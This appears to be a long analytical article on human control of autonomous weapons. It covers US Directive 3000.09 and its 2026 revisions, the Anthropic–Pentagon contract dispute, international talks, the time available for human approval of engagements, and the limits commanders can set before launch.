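Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

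The US Department of Defense exempts four uses from this senior review. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second, which matters most in practice, covers supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks. In a saturation attack, the enemy sends so many missiles or drones at once that the defence cannot handle them one by one. The third covers supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. The fourth covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

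| Weapon and use | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Munition that attacks only launchers an operator has selected, with no other mode | No |
| The same munition with a mode in which it picks its own launchers | Yes |
| Supervised gun on a crewed warship, firing at a salvo of missiles | No |
| Supervised gun at a base, choosing attackers on foot as targets | Yes |
| Device that stops lorry engines with microwaves, by itself | No |

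The gun at the base is in the table because the exemptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The Pentagon sends a proposal for an autonomous weapon that targets people to the three officials rather than forbidding it.

The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can interrupt "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It sets no minimum time for doing so, and the exemption applies to the attacks in which operators have the least time.

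A large enough change to an approved weapon or its use requires a new review. Retraining the launcher-hunting munition to attack pickup trucks would probably qualify, as would sending it into a city when officials approved it for open country. Commanders also need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver does not cover the general rule on human judgment or the separate section on testing.

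#### What testing has to show

Developers have to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody expected. The munition should therefore be tested with decoys, jamming and launchers under unfamiliar netting, not only on clear video of launchers in a field. After the weapon enters service, its owners must collect data from it and check that software changes have not damaged its safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

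The directive sets no maximum error rate, so an official cannot use it to determine whether hitting one wrong lorry in 300 attacks is acceptable. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

Testing also takes staff and money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't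 always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The unit that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and it did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09 itself. But the directive requires AI weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, and some project teams seem to lack the help they need to follow it.

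### The claim that a human is always in the loop

Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop. It does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in its text. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

In 2026, a Pentagon official nonetheless told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. That misdescribes the directive's text. The official also made the more cautious claim that a human is in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This could be true if the critical decision is to switch the weapon on, so it does not establish whether a person approves each target.

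Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be accurate about the AI tools in question, but it does not cover every automatic weapon. A ship's gun, for example, can fire at missiles by following fixed rules without using AI.

The statement appeared alongside evidence that practice may change. Bloomberg had seen a revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without a public announcement, which describes current systems as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of war may even require completely autonomous systems, though it also recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the story, notes that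 the document does not supply them. The passage about future systems does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that someone will always be in the loop.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not require a human to approve attacks.

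IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the update by late September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. It is therefore not known what the update changes. The department may have finished a version privately, as it did with the April doctrine, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in force.

Proposals for revising the directive differ. Just Security argued in July for updating the definitions and leaving the rest of the policy largely unchanged. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would close a large gap, since the directive's reviews do not cover software that only draws up a target list. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, since he trusts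 the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully write the human's central role into law.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is stronger than the directive's, which requires only a design that allows such judgment, but it leaves "appropriate" undefined. The bill would also require systems to have a means of human intervention or termination, and the military to record the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. With those records, an investigator could see what the software had shown the officer who approved a strike.

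The draft would also cover more than weapons that fire by themselves. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, and from using it to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment.

None of this is law yet. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers for the next Congress. The bill still seems to have been unfinished in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, an article about a new US autonomous warfare command. It is not clear whether the human-judgment provisions will survive the negotiations.

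### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to impose a stricter rule by contract. It sold the models to the Pentagon with safeguards against their use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

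Anthropic's main reason was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not dependable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that national defence might one day need them. He did not object to military use in general. US forces reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, with people approving the attacks.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. NSPM-11 later made part of this reasoning policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, unless an agency head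 grants a waiver of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many see the clause on ending contracts as a response to the dispute.

The Pentagon has a good argument that companies should not make such rules. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, another company might choose different limits, and a brigade should not discover mid-battle that its supplier has switched off its software. But refusing to sell a model for one purpose is different from building in a hidden off switch. "Any lawful use" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons as such. For Claude, the explicit ban came from Anthropic's clause. If the department had no such use in mind, keeping the clause would have restricted it little in the short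 run, which suggests that the quarrel was mostly over authority.

By October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

### What other governments say they want

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, this requirement varies with the situation and does not guarantee human involvement in every shot. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news story from 72news.ru, mentions the report in a single line, which does not show what rule ministers were considering or whether they have changed it.

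China has left itself the most freedom to develop autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover one with an abort key. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde says China carefully keeps its policy ambiguous, according to the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*.

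Kommersant's *WP* reports that Russia opposes a binding treaty and considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Israel also considers existing law adequate. The United States objects on similar grounds, but adds that a non-binding text would be quicker to adopt and revise, and would avoid separate rules for the states that ratify a treaty.

The military analyst David Sharp offers a more pragmatic explanation in The Insider's *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия*. He thinks that countries which expect to fight will not give up an advantage, and that they fear facing an enemy who has not signed the same agreement. He points to European states leaving the anti-personnel mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. His account fits how governments have voted, though it cannot show that their legal arguments are insincere.

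### The vote in New York and the compromise in Geneva

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour and five against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Such resolutions are not binding, and several of the states with the most advanced weapons did not vote for this one.

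The talks moved to Geneva for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held from 16 to 20 November. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Russia delayed the opening by refusing to approve the agenda, to protest a procedure that let the European Union and NGOs speak as observers.

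Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 states favoured binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the process finished in one year.

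The conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, postponing the main disagreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

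The experts will start from a weaker text than they had in the summer. The American and Russian delegations had removed the human review of AI-selected targets, along with requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably. References to explainability and traceability also disappeared from the September report. Without those references, a state could promise human judgment and still field software whose decisions no investigator could reconstruct.

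## Working out whether there is time for a human to decide

Neither international law nor US policy clearly requires a person to approve each attack, so whether a person does will depend largely on whether there is time. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the whole process runs at human speed as long as a human makes the decision, and that an enemy who lets machines decide could be faster by orders of magnitude. Much of its evidence comes from computer security, where attackers now exploit newly disclosed software flaws within a day on average. In physical combat, however, missiles and drones take time to fly, and a force can calculate how much of that time a person can use to decide.

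### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds left for a human decision after sensing, tracking and the weapon's flight have taken theirs. The calculation starts with the time between detecting a threat and the latest useful launch, which is the last moment when firing would still work. It then subtracts the time that sensors and computers need to establish what the object is doing. For a defence against an incoming missile, this gives:

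time for a person = (D − K) / v − K / u − s

D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, K is the distance from the ship at which the interceptor has to hit the missile, and v is the missile's speed. The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from D to K. The interceptor's average speed is u, so K / u is its flight time to the meeting point. The last term, s, is the time for sensing and tracking.

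Navies often quote a "reaction time" instead. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article in the journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which works for the US Navy, defines it as the time from detection to missile launch. That includes the time taken by both the computers and the crew, so a ship with a ten-second reaction time may leave its officers only two seconds.

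### A missile flying at a ship

Suppose a warship's radar stands 20 m above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 m. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away. (The usual approximation, with heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√20 + √5).) The interceptor averages 900 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km away so that debris does not strike the ship. Tracking takes 8 seconds. These numbers are illustrative.

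| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.3 s | 22.6 s |
| Minus interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Minus tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Left for a person | about 62 s | about 9 s |

An officer with 62 seconds can study the track, check whether a friendly aircraft should be in that part of the sky, and ask a colleague, but if she has nine seconds, she can only answer one question she has prepared for.

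The faster missile also leaves much less time to recover from a miss. Suppose the captain wants to be able to fire again if the first interceptor misses, and the crew needs three seconds to see that it has missed. The officer still has about 50 seconds before the first launch against the slower missile, but none against the faster one, because the ship would have to launch about a second before its radar could detect the missile.

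Better equipment can add time. Boord and Hoffman note in *Missile Defense Problem*, an engineering text, that raising a radar to four times its height can double its horizon against very low-flying missiles, though a ship has little room to raise one. A radar at 80 m, perhaps on a helicopter, would detect the missile in the example at about 46 km, giving the officer 27 seconds instead of nine. Faster interceptors help too. In one of their examples, the defence launches ten seconds after detecting a Mach 1 missile 56 km away. A Mach 1 interceptor meets it 26 km out, and a Mach 3 interceptor 39 km out.

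Crews have already had to defend their ships within seconds. The US destroyer Carney spent about six months in and around the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement had launched from Yemen. *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (Stancy) quotes its commander as saying that an engagement with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". That includes the time the ship's computers needed. Task & Purpose describes a much slower attack, in which twelve drones and two cruise missiles came over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. A single rule for the whole ship, written for one of these situations, would have worked badly in the other.

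A crew can also fail to use the time it has. When an Iraqi jet fired on the USS Stark in 1987, the crew had about two minutes before impact, but the lookout's report of an incoming missile never reached the officer directing the ship's weapons, according to Station HYPO, a naval history blog.

### Forty drones in two minutes

Attack drones are often much slower than missiles. A drone flying at 50 m/s is five minutes away when a radar detects it at 15 km, which is plenty of time for a person to decide about one drone.

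Suppose 40 drones reach a base within two minutes, and each approval to fire takes an operator 15 seconds. If operators can judge a drone only as it comes within range of the guns, they must fit 600 seconds of work into 120 seconds. The base needs at least five operators, and even five have no time to confer about an odd-looking track. They are short of time because there are so many drones, not because any one drone requires an especially fast reaction.

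Early warning reduces that number because operators can work through the queue while the drones are still approaching. If they can start approving as soon as each drone appears at 15 km, two operators would finish in about five minutes and, in theory, approve every drone before it came within 2 km. One operator would fall behind about halfway through the raid.

The weapons may be slower than the operators. Boord and Hoffman note that a defence can usually launch only one interceptor at a time, with a fixed interval between launches. If the base can engage one drone every ten seconds, it needs 400 seconds to engage all 40, even though five operators together can approve an engagement every three seconds. Removing the operators would not save the base, because the launcher would still be too slow.

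Volume and speed can also combine. If four of the 1,000 m/s missiles reach the ship together, one officer has to divide her nine seconds among them, which leaves just over two seconds for each.

### How long people take

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the equipment's delay. These times apply to an operator who is waiting for a particular alarm and has already decided to press the abort key when it comes, so they leave out any time she needs to work out whether the alarm is right.

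A person can be too slow even when reacting without deliberation. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police training, cites an experiment in which suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise a gun and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to fire back.

Identifying one object in a clear picture takes somewhat longer, and people make mistakes when rushed. A combat drill in *Examining cognition in action* gives participants one second to recognise a life-size image of an armed person and fire. In laboratory versions, people decide whether someone is holding a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that when participants had 630 milliseconds to respond, they shot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed White ones. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tended to appear in their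 response times instead. These times are relevant to a soldier at close range, and perhaps to an operator confirming that an object on screen is a drone.

An operator who looks up from another task has to understand a whole scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated motorway videos lasting from one to 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their errors in the number and position of the cars stopped falling at video lengths between seven and 12 seconds, but their errors about speed were still falling at 20 seconds.

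Lu and colleagues also cite simulator studies of drivers taking over from an automated car. The drivers looked up after half a second and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but they needed at least eight seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. A weapons operator might likewise have her hand on the controls well before she understands what is happening.

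Few public measurements exist of how long people take to approve real military targets. The closest substitute is *Police Perfection* (Shortland, Thompson and Alison, 2020), a study in which 96 senior British police officers listened to recordings of three police and two military dilemmas, each with a choice between two unattractive options. After hearing a recording, the officers took 22 seconds on average to say they understood the situation and another 14 to choose and commit to an option. Individual times varied widely, from under four seconds to more than 100 for understanding alone.

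Approving a strike on the launcher beside the farmhouse would probably take longer than those 36 seconds, since the police officers had no video to study and no intelligence to check. Still, a 36-second decision would fit into the 62 seconds that the slower missile leaves, but not into nine. In nine seconds, a prepared officer may be able to act as a fail-safe by noticing that the "missile" is a friendly aircraft, but she cannot weigh a moral dilemma she has not considered before.

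### Where the time pressure comes from

A human may not have time to approve a tactical decision because the threat moves too fast, because too many decisions arise at once, or because a force has chosen a tempo that leaves no time. The table shows which of these causes apply to several attacks, again with illustrative numbers.

| Situation | What sets the deadline | Time for a person | What could add time |
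|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a tank from 60 m, at 200 m/s | Physics | None: it arrives in 0.3 s | Nothing at that range |
| Missile flying at a ship at 1,000 m/s | Physics | About 9 s | A higher radar, a faster interceptor |
| Forty drones in two minutes | Volume | 3 s per drone for one operator, 15 s for five | More operators, earlier detection |
| Rocket launcher that may drive away | The launcher's next move | Often minutes | A drone that keeps following it |
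| Headquarters building on a strike list | The commander's schedule | Hours or days | A later strike |

To tell whether there is time for a person to decide, a commander can ask what would happen if that person took another minute. A rocket fired at a tank would hit it. In a drone attack, some of the drones would get through unless more operators were on duty, while an enemy headquarters would still be there.

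When a threat arrives too fast for a person to decide how to respond, people have to make their decisions beforehand. Ousborne argued in 1993 that operators should manage a ship's defences through rules set in advance rather than by reacting to each threat in real time. But a short flight time does not always rule out a human decision. C-RAM's operator has only seconds, yet she can still authorise each shot because she has so little to check.

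How many drones people can decide on one by one depends partly on how many operators a base can afford. A base can train five operators for a raid of 40 drones, but at the same rate it would need 50 for a raid of 400. Beyond some point, it has to let operators approve firing on groups of drones or let the system fire by itself.

US forces chose their own tempo in the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon's Maven targeting software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding large language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds, and that the military was becoming less able to cross-check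 them.

An attacker may have good reasons for such a pace, such as destroying air defences before their crews disperse or hitting many sites while surprise lasts. But a commander who accepts less checking in exchange for those benefits has made a choice, and should be able to defend it. If the commander set the schedule, it is misleading to say that no human could have kept up.

The claim that a rival could be faster by orders of magnitude is also doubtful for many attacks, because human approval often takes up only a small part of the kill chain. Suppose a drone needs 15 minutes to find a launcher and a munition needs ten to reach it. A four-minute review lengthens the attack from 25 minutes to 29, so a rival who skipped it would save about a seventh of the time. If the radio link held, an officer could review the target while the munition was on its way and add no delay.

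The Cipher Brief is more convincing when it argues that a reviewer who cannot check anything adds delay without adding safety. It recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until review is possible, or else admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls accordingly. Slowing down is at least an option when the force itself chose the tempo.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

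In April 2026 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt, and ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives C-RAM and the systems that shield vehicles from rockets as examples. The rule would mainly apply to non-time-critical attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

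ARI based its choice of five seconds on research on drivers and combat identification. It says people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. It puts the upper limit at ten seconds because soldiers were worse at identifying targets when position reports were about ten seconds late.

This evidence supports the number only weakly. The driver research is the motorway study by Lu and colleagues, which did not test five seconds. Its participants' picture of the traffic kept improving until somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, and they needed 20 or more to judge speeds. They also did not have to make any decisions. The ten-second limit comes from a different problem, which is that position reports are out of date if they arrive late. An operator who takes ten seconds over live video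 still has current information.

ARI describes five seconds as the lower end of what is workable, and says operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. It concedes that less than ten seconds was not enough for the US Patriot operator whose battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

An operator could also satisfy the rule without deciding anything. She could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes by waiting five seconds each time and then pressing the key. If ten recommendations appeared together and their five-second waits ran at the same time, she would have half a second for each. A workable law would have to guarantee each operator the full time for each target.

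The five-second delay would usually do little to hinder the attacks it covers. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves 83 metres in that time, and a munition can track it meanwhile. The requirement that somebody be able to see the attack and stop it is a bigger problem, because nobody can do so once jamming has cut the link. Forces would therefore need waivers to use munitions that finish their attacks alone. ARI intends this, because it wants full autonomy to be an exception that commanders have to justify, and that shift in the burden of proof may be more useful than the delay.

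The main objection is that a rival will not wait for a human to decide. ARI accepts that the rule would put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy whose systems engage at machine speed. How much this matters depends on the engagement. Once a missile is in flight, the ship it is aimed at has the same time to respond whether or not a person approved the launch. But if two armoured vehicles spot each other at the same moment, five seconds could easily decide which crew survives. ARI's examples of exempt cases involve incoming projectiles, so a crew facing a tank might need a waiver.

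If commanders waived the five-second minimum wherever the enemy could shoot back, it would apply mostly to attacks that already allowed five seconds, and for those it is far too short. In ARI's example, an intelligence officer on a destroyer approves a strike on a fast attack boat after reading only the software's 94 percent confidence score. A boat 10 km away, moving at 20 m/s, would need more than eight minutes to reach the destroyer. Unless the boat could fire missiles from that distance, the officer could have several minutes to ask what the other 6 percent meant. ARI would let the armed services and their commanders set longer minimums, but Congress could reasonably require minutes rather than seconds for planned strikes.

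## Choosing between approving each attack, supervising it and setting limits in advance

When there are minutes rather than seconds to decide, a force can choose how a person controls the weapon. The person can approve each attack, supervise the weapon and stop it if necessary, or set limits before launch and let the weapon operate within them. The choice affects how much the person knows when deciding and how much time there is afterwards for the facts to change.

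Suppose the munition hunting the launcher searches for up to ten minutes and its final dive takes 20 seconds. A bus travelling at 60 km/h covers about 330 metres in 20 seconds and 10 kilometres in ten minutes. An officer who approves the dive has to look for civilians along a few hundred metres of road, but an officer who decides only at launch has to consider every vehicle within 10 kilometres of the search area.

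| Where the person decides | What she knows | What can change afterwards | What she can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | Which vehicle it is and who is visible nearby | Whatever happens during the dive | The attack, by withholding approval, and perhaps the dive while the link holds |
| Supervises and can abort | The same, if she is watching when the munition picks a vehicle | The same, plus anything she missed | The dive, if she reacts within 20 seconds |
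| Sets limits before launch | The kind of target, the map and the latest intelligence | Who and what is in the area, for ten minutes | Nothing |

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe the problem as distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Approving each attack keeps that distance short only if the person deliberates. If she approves whatever target the software proposes without deliberating, they write, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

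### The limits a commander can set

Boulanin and colleagues drew on a 2019 workshop whose participants disagreed about whether better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties of autonomous weapons. Participants on both sides still agreed that users need at least three kinds of control: over the weapon's settings, over the place where they use it, and through supervision. A commander can decide most of the first two before launch.

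The commander first limits the kind of target. The munition compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends restricting such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because the legal status of these objects rarely changes between launch and strike. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A munition set to attack converted utility trucks may also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's restriction would probably allow attacks on rocket launchers but would rule out attacks on pickup trucks.

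The commander also sets the area, and can mark schools or hospitals inside it as places the munition must not strike. Sometimes she can control who is there, as when navies and air forces declare exclusion zones or armies put barriers and warning signs around minefields. Boulanin and colleagues caution that even with these measures in place, she must still judge whether an attack is lawful.

A time limit keeps the munition from acting on old information. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention on sea mines as a precedent. The convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

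Treaties have limited numbers too. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions and each detects and engages a single target object. For the brigade, a limit on numbers might mean launching one munition and checking the result before launching another. A smaller warhead limits the harm from each attack.

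Finally, the commander decides what should make the munition abort its mission. It might destroy itself or return to a set place if it crosses the boundary, runs out of time or detects a fault. She also has to choose what it does if it loses its radio link. The ICRC wants any weapon that its user cannot switch off to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon.

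A commander can partly make up for a weak limit by tightening others. If she cannot observe the area, she can narrow the target profile and shorten the search. But Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments, and most roads would not meet that description. Limits also depend on the munition working as it did in testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification means less for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, where an enemy can feed it misleading data.

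### One munition, two search areas

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the search area matters. A one-shot loitering munition attacks the first object it classifies as a military vehicle. It searches an area of 10 km² that contains two military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, and it encounters them in random order. It classifies a military vehicle correctly with probability 0.9 and misclassifies a civilian vehicle as military with probability 0.01, so its maker could truthfully say that it spares civilian vehicles 99 percent of the time.

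If the munition scanned every vehicle once without attacking, it would on average identify 1.8 military vehicles correctly (2 × 0.9) and mistake 0.5 civilian vehicles for military ones (50 × 0.01). About 22 percent of its attacks (0.5 / 2.3) will therefore be on civilian vehicles. In a smaller area with the same two targets and only ten civilian vehicles, the share is about 5 percent (0.1 / 1.9). The software is equally accurate in both areas, but the smaller one has fewer civilian vehicles to misidentify.

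These shares apply if the software assesses a vehicle afresh at every encounter. If it always produces the same result for the same vehicle, the shares fall to about 16 and 4 percent. The next table uses the simpler assumption to show what happens when the commander changes the settings or the facts change after launch.

| Situation | Correct recognitions | Mistakes | Share of attacks that are wrong |
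|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km², 50 civilian vehicles | 1.8 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Same area, stricter matching (0.7 and 0.001) | 1.4 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Smaller area, 10 civilian vehicles | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Smaller area, 50 more civilian vehicles arrive | 1.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Smaller area, both targets drive away | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

Stricter matching reduces mistakes more than the smaller area does, but the munition overlooks real launchers more often. The last two rows show why the commander needs a time limit. A shorter search leaves less time for refugees to drive in or for the launchers to leave, although it doesn't lower the share of wrong attacks while the same vehicles stay in the area.

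The number of munitions matters because there may be more of them than military targets. Suppose the brigade sends five into the larger area and each searches until it finds something to attack. Even if they ignore wrecks, only two can hit a military vehicle, so at least three will hit civilian ones.

An officer's approval can be added to these limits. Suppose an officer checks every vehicle the munition proposes in the larger area, and rejects four out of five mistakes and one in 20 real targets. The share of wrong attacks would fall from 22 percent to between 5 and 6 percent, about the same improvement as using the smaller area without her approval. Using both would reduce it to about 1 percent. Her error rates are guesses, and a rushed officer might do much worse.

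The law does not settle which of these percentages is acceptable. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares military manuals and notes that Norway's allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not lawful, while France's and Spain's require reasonable certainty. In theory, even the munition that is wrong 22 percent of the time could pass the Norwegian test. Sari thinks we should not look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. The ICRC is stricter and considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike. This standard might rule out both search areas.

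Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, is more willing to rely on limits. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he imagines a munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. He suggests a commander could still use it by launching it at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. She would still not know which vehicle the munition would hit, but she would have good reason to think it wouldn't be a bus full of children.

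This is a sensible use of limits, but it works only because testers had already discovered the problem with buses. It also depends on buses keeping to a peacetime timetable, and in a town under attack they may well be carrying evacuees at night.

### The case for deciding earlier

A commander who sets limits in advance has time to consult a lawyer and look at a map, and can apply the same standard to every attack. Several writers go further and argue that it is better to exercise human judgment just before launch, or even at the design stage, than at the moment of attack.

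Hepworth and colleagues object to the word "control" because they say it assumes simple machines and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a leader explains the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and the risk she will accept, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. The brigade's commander might say that the launchers must not fire on the town tonight and that no attack may endanger the villages, then let people and machines decide how to do this.

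Large forces already work this way, since no general approves every shot. But the approach relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant who found the launcher abandoned beside a crowded bus stop would realise that destroying it no longer helped the town, whereas a munition that matches shapes would still attack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts. With present munitions, somebody still has to translate the commander's purpose into a target profile, an area and a time limit, which leave out much of that purpose.

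Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating opaque autonomous systems somewhat like working dogs, with a "handler" rather than a "user". Handlers have to learn what their system can and cannot do, and they remain clearly responsible for what happens when they release it. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A munition may reliably hit enemy vehicles whether or not civilians are nearby. A handler who understood this could trust it in open country but refuse to launch it near a market.

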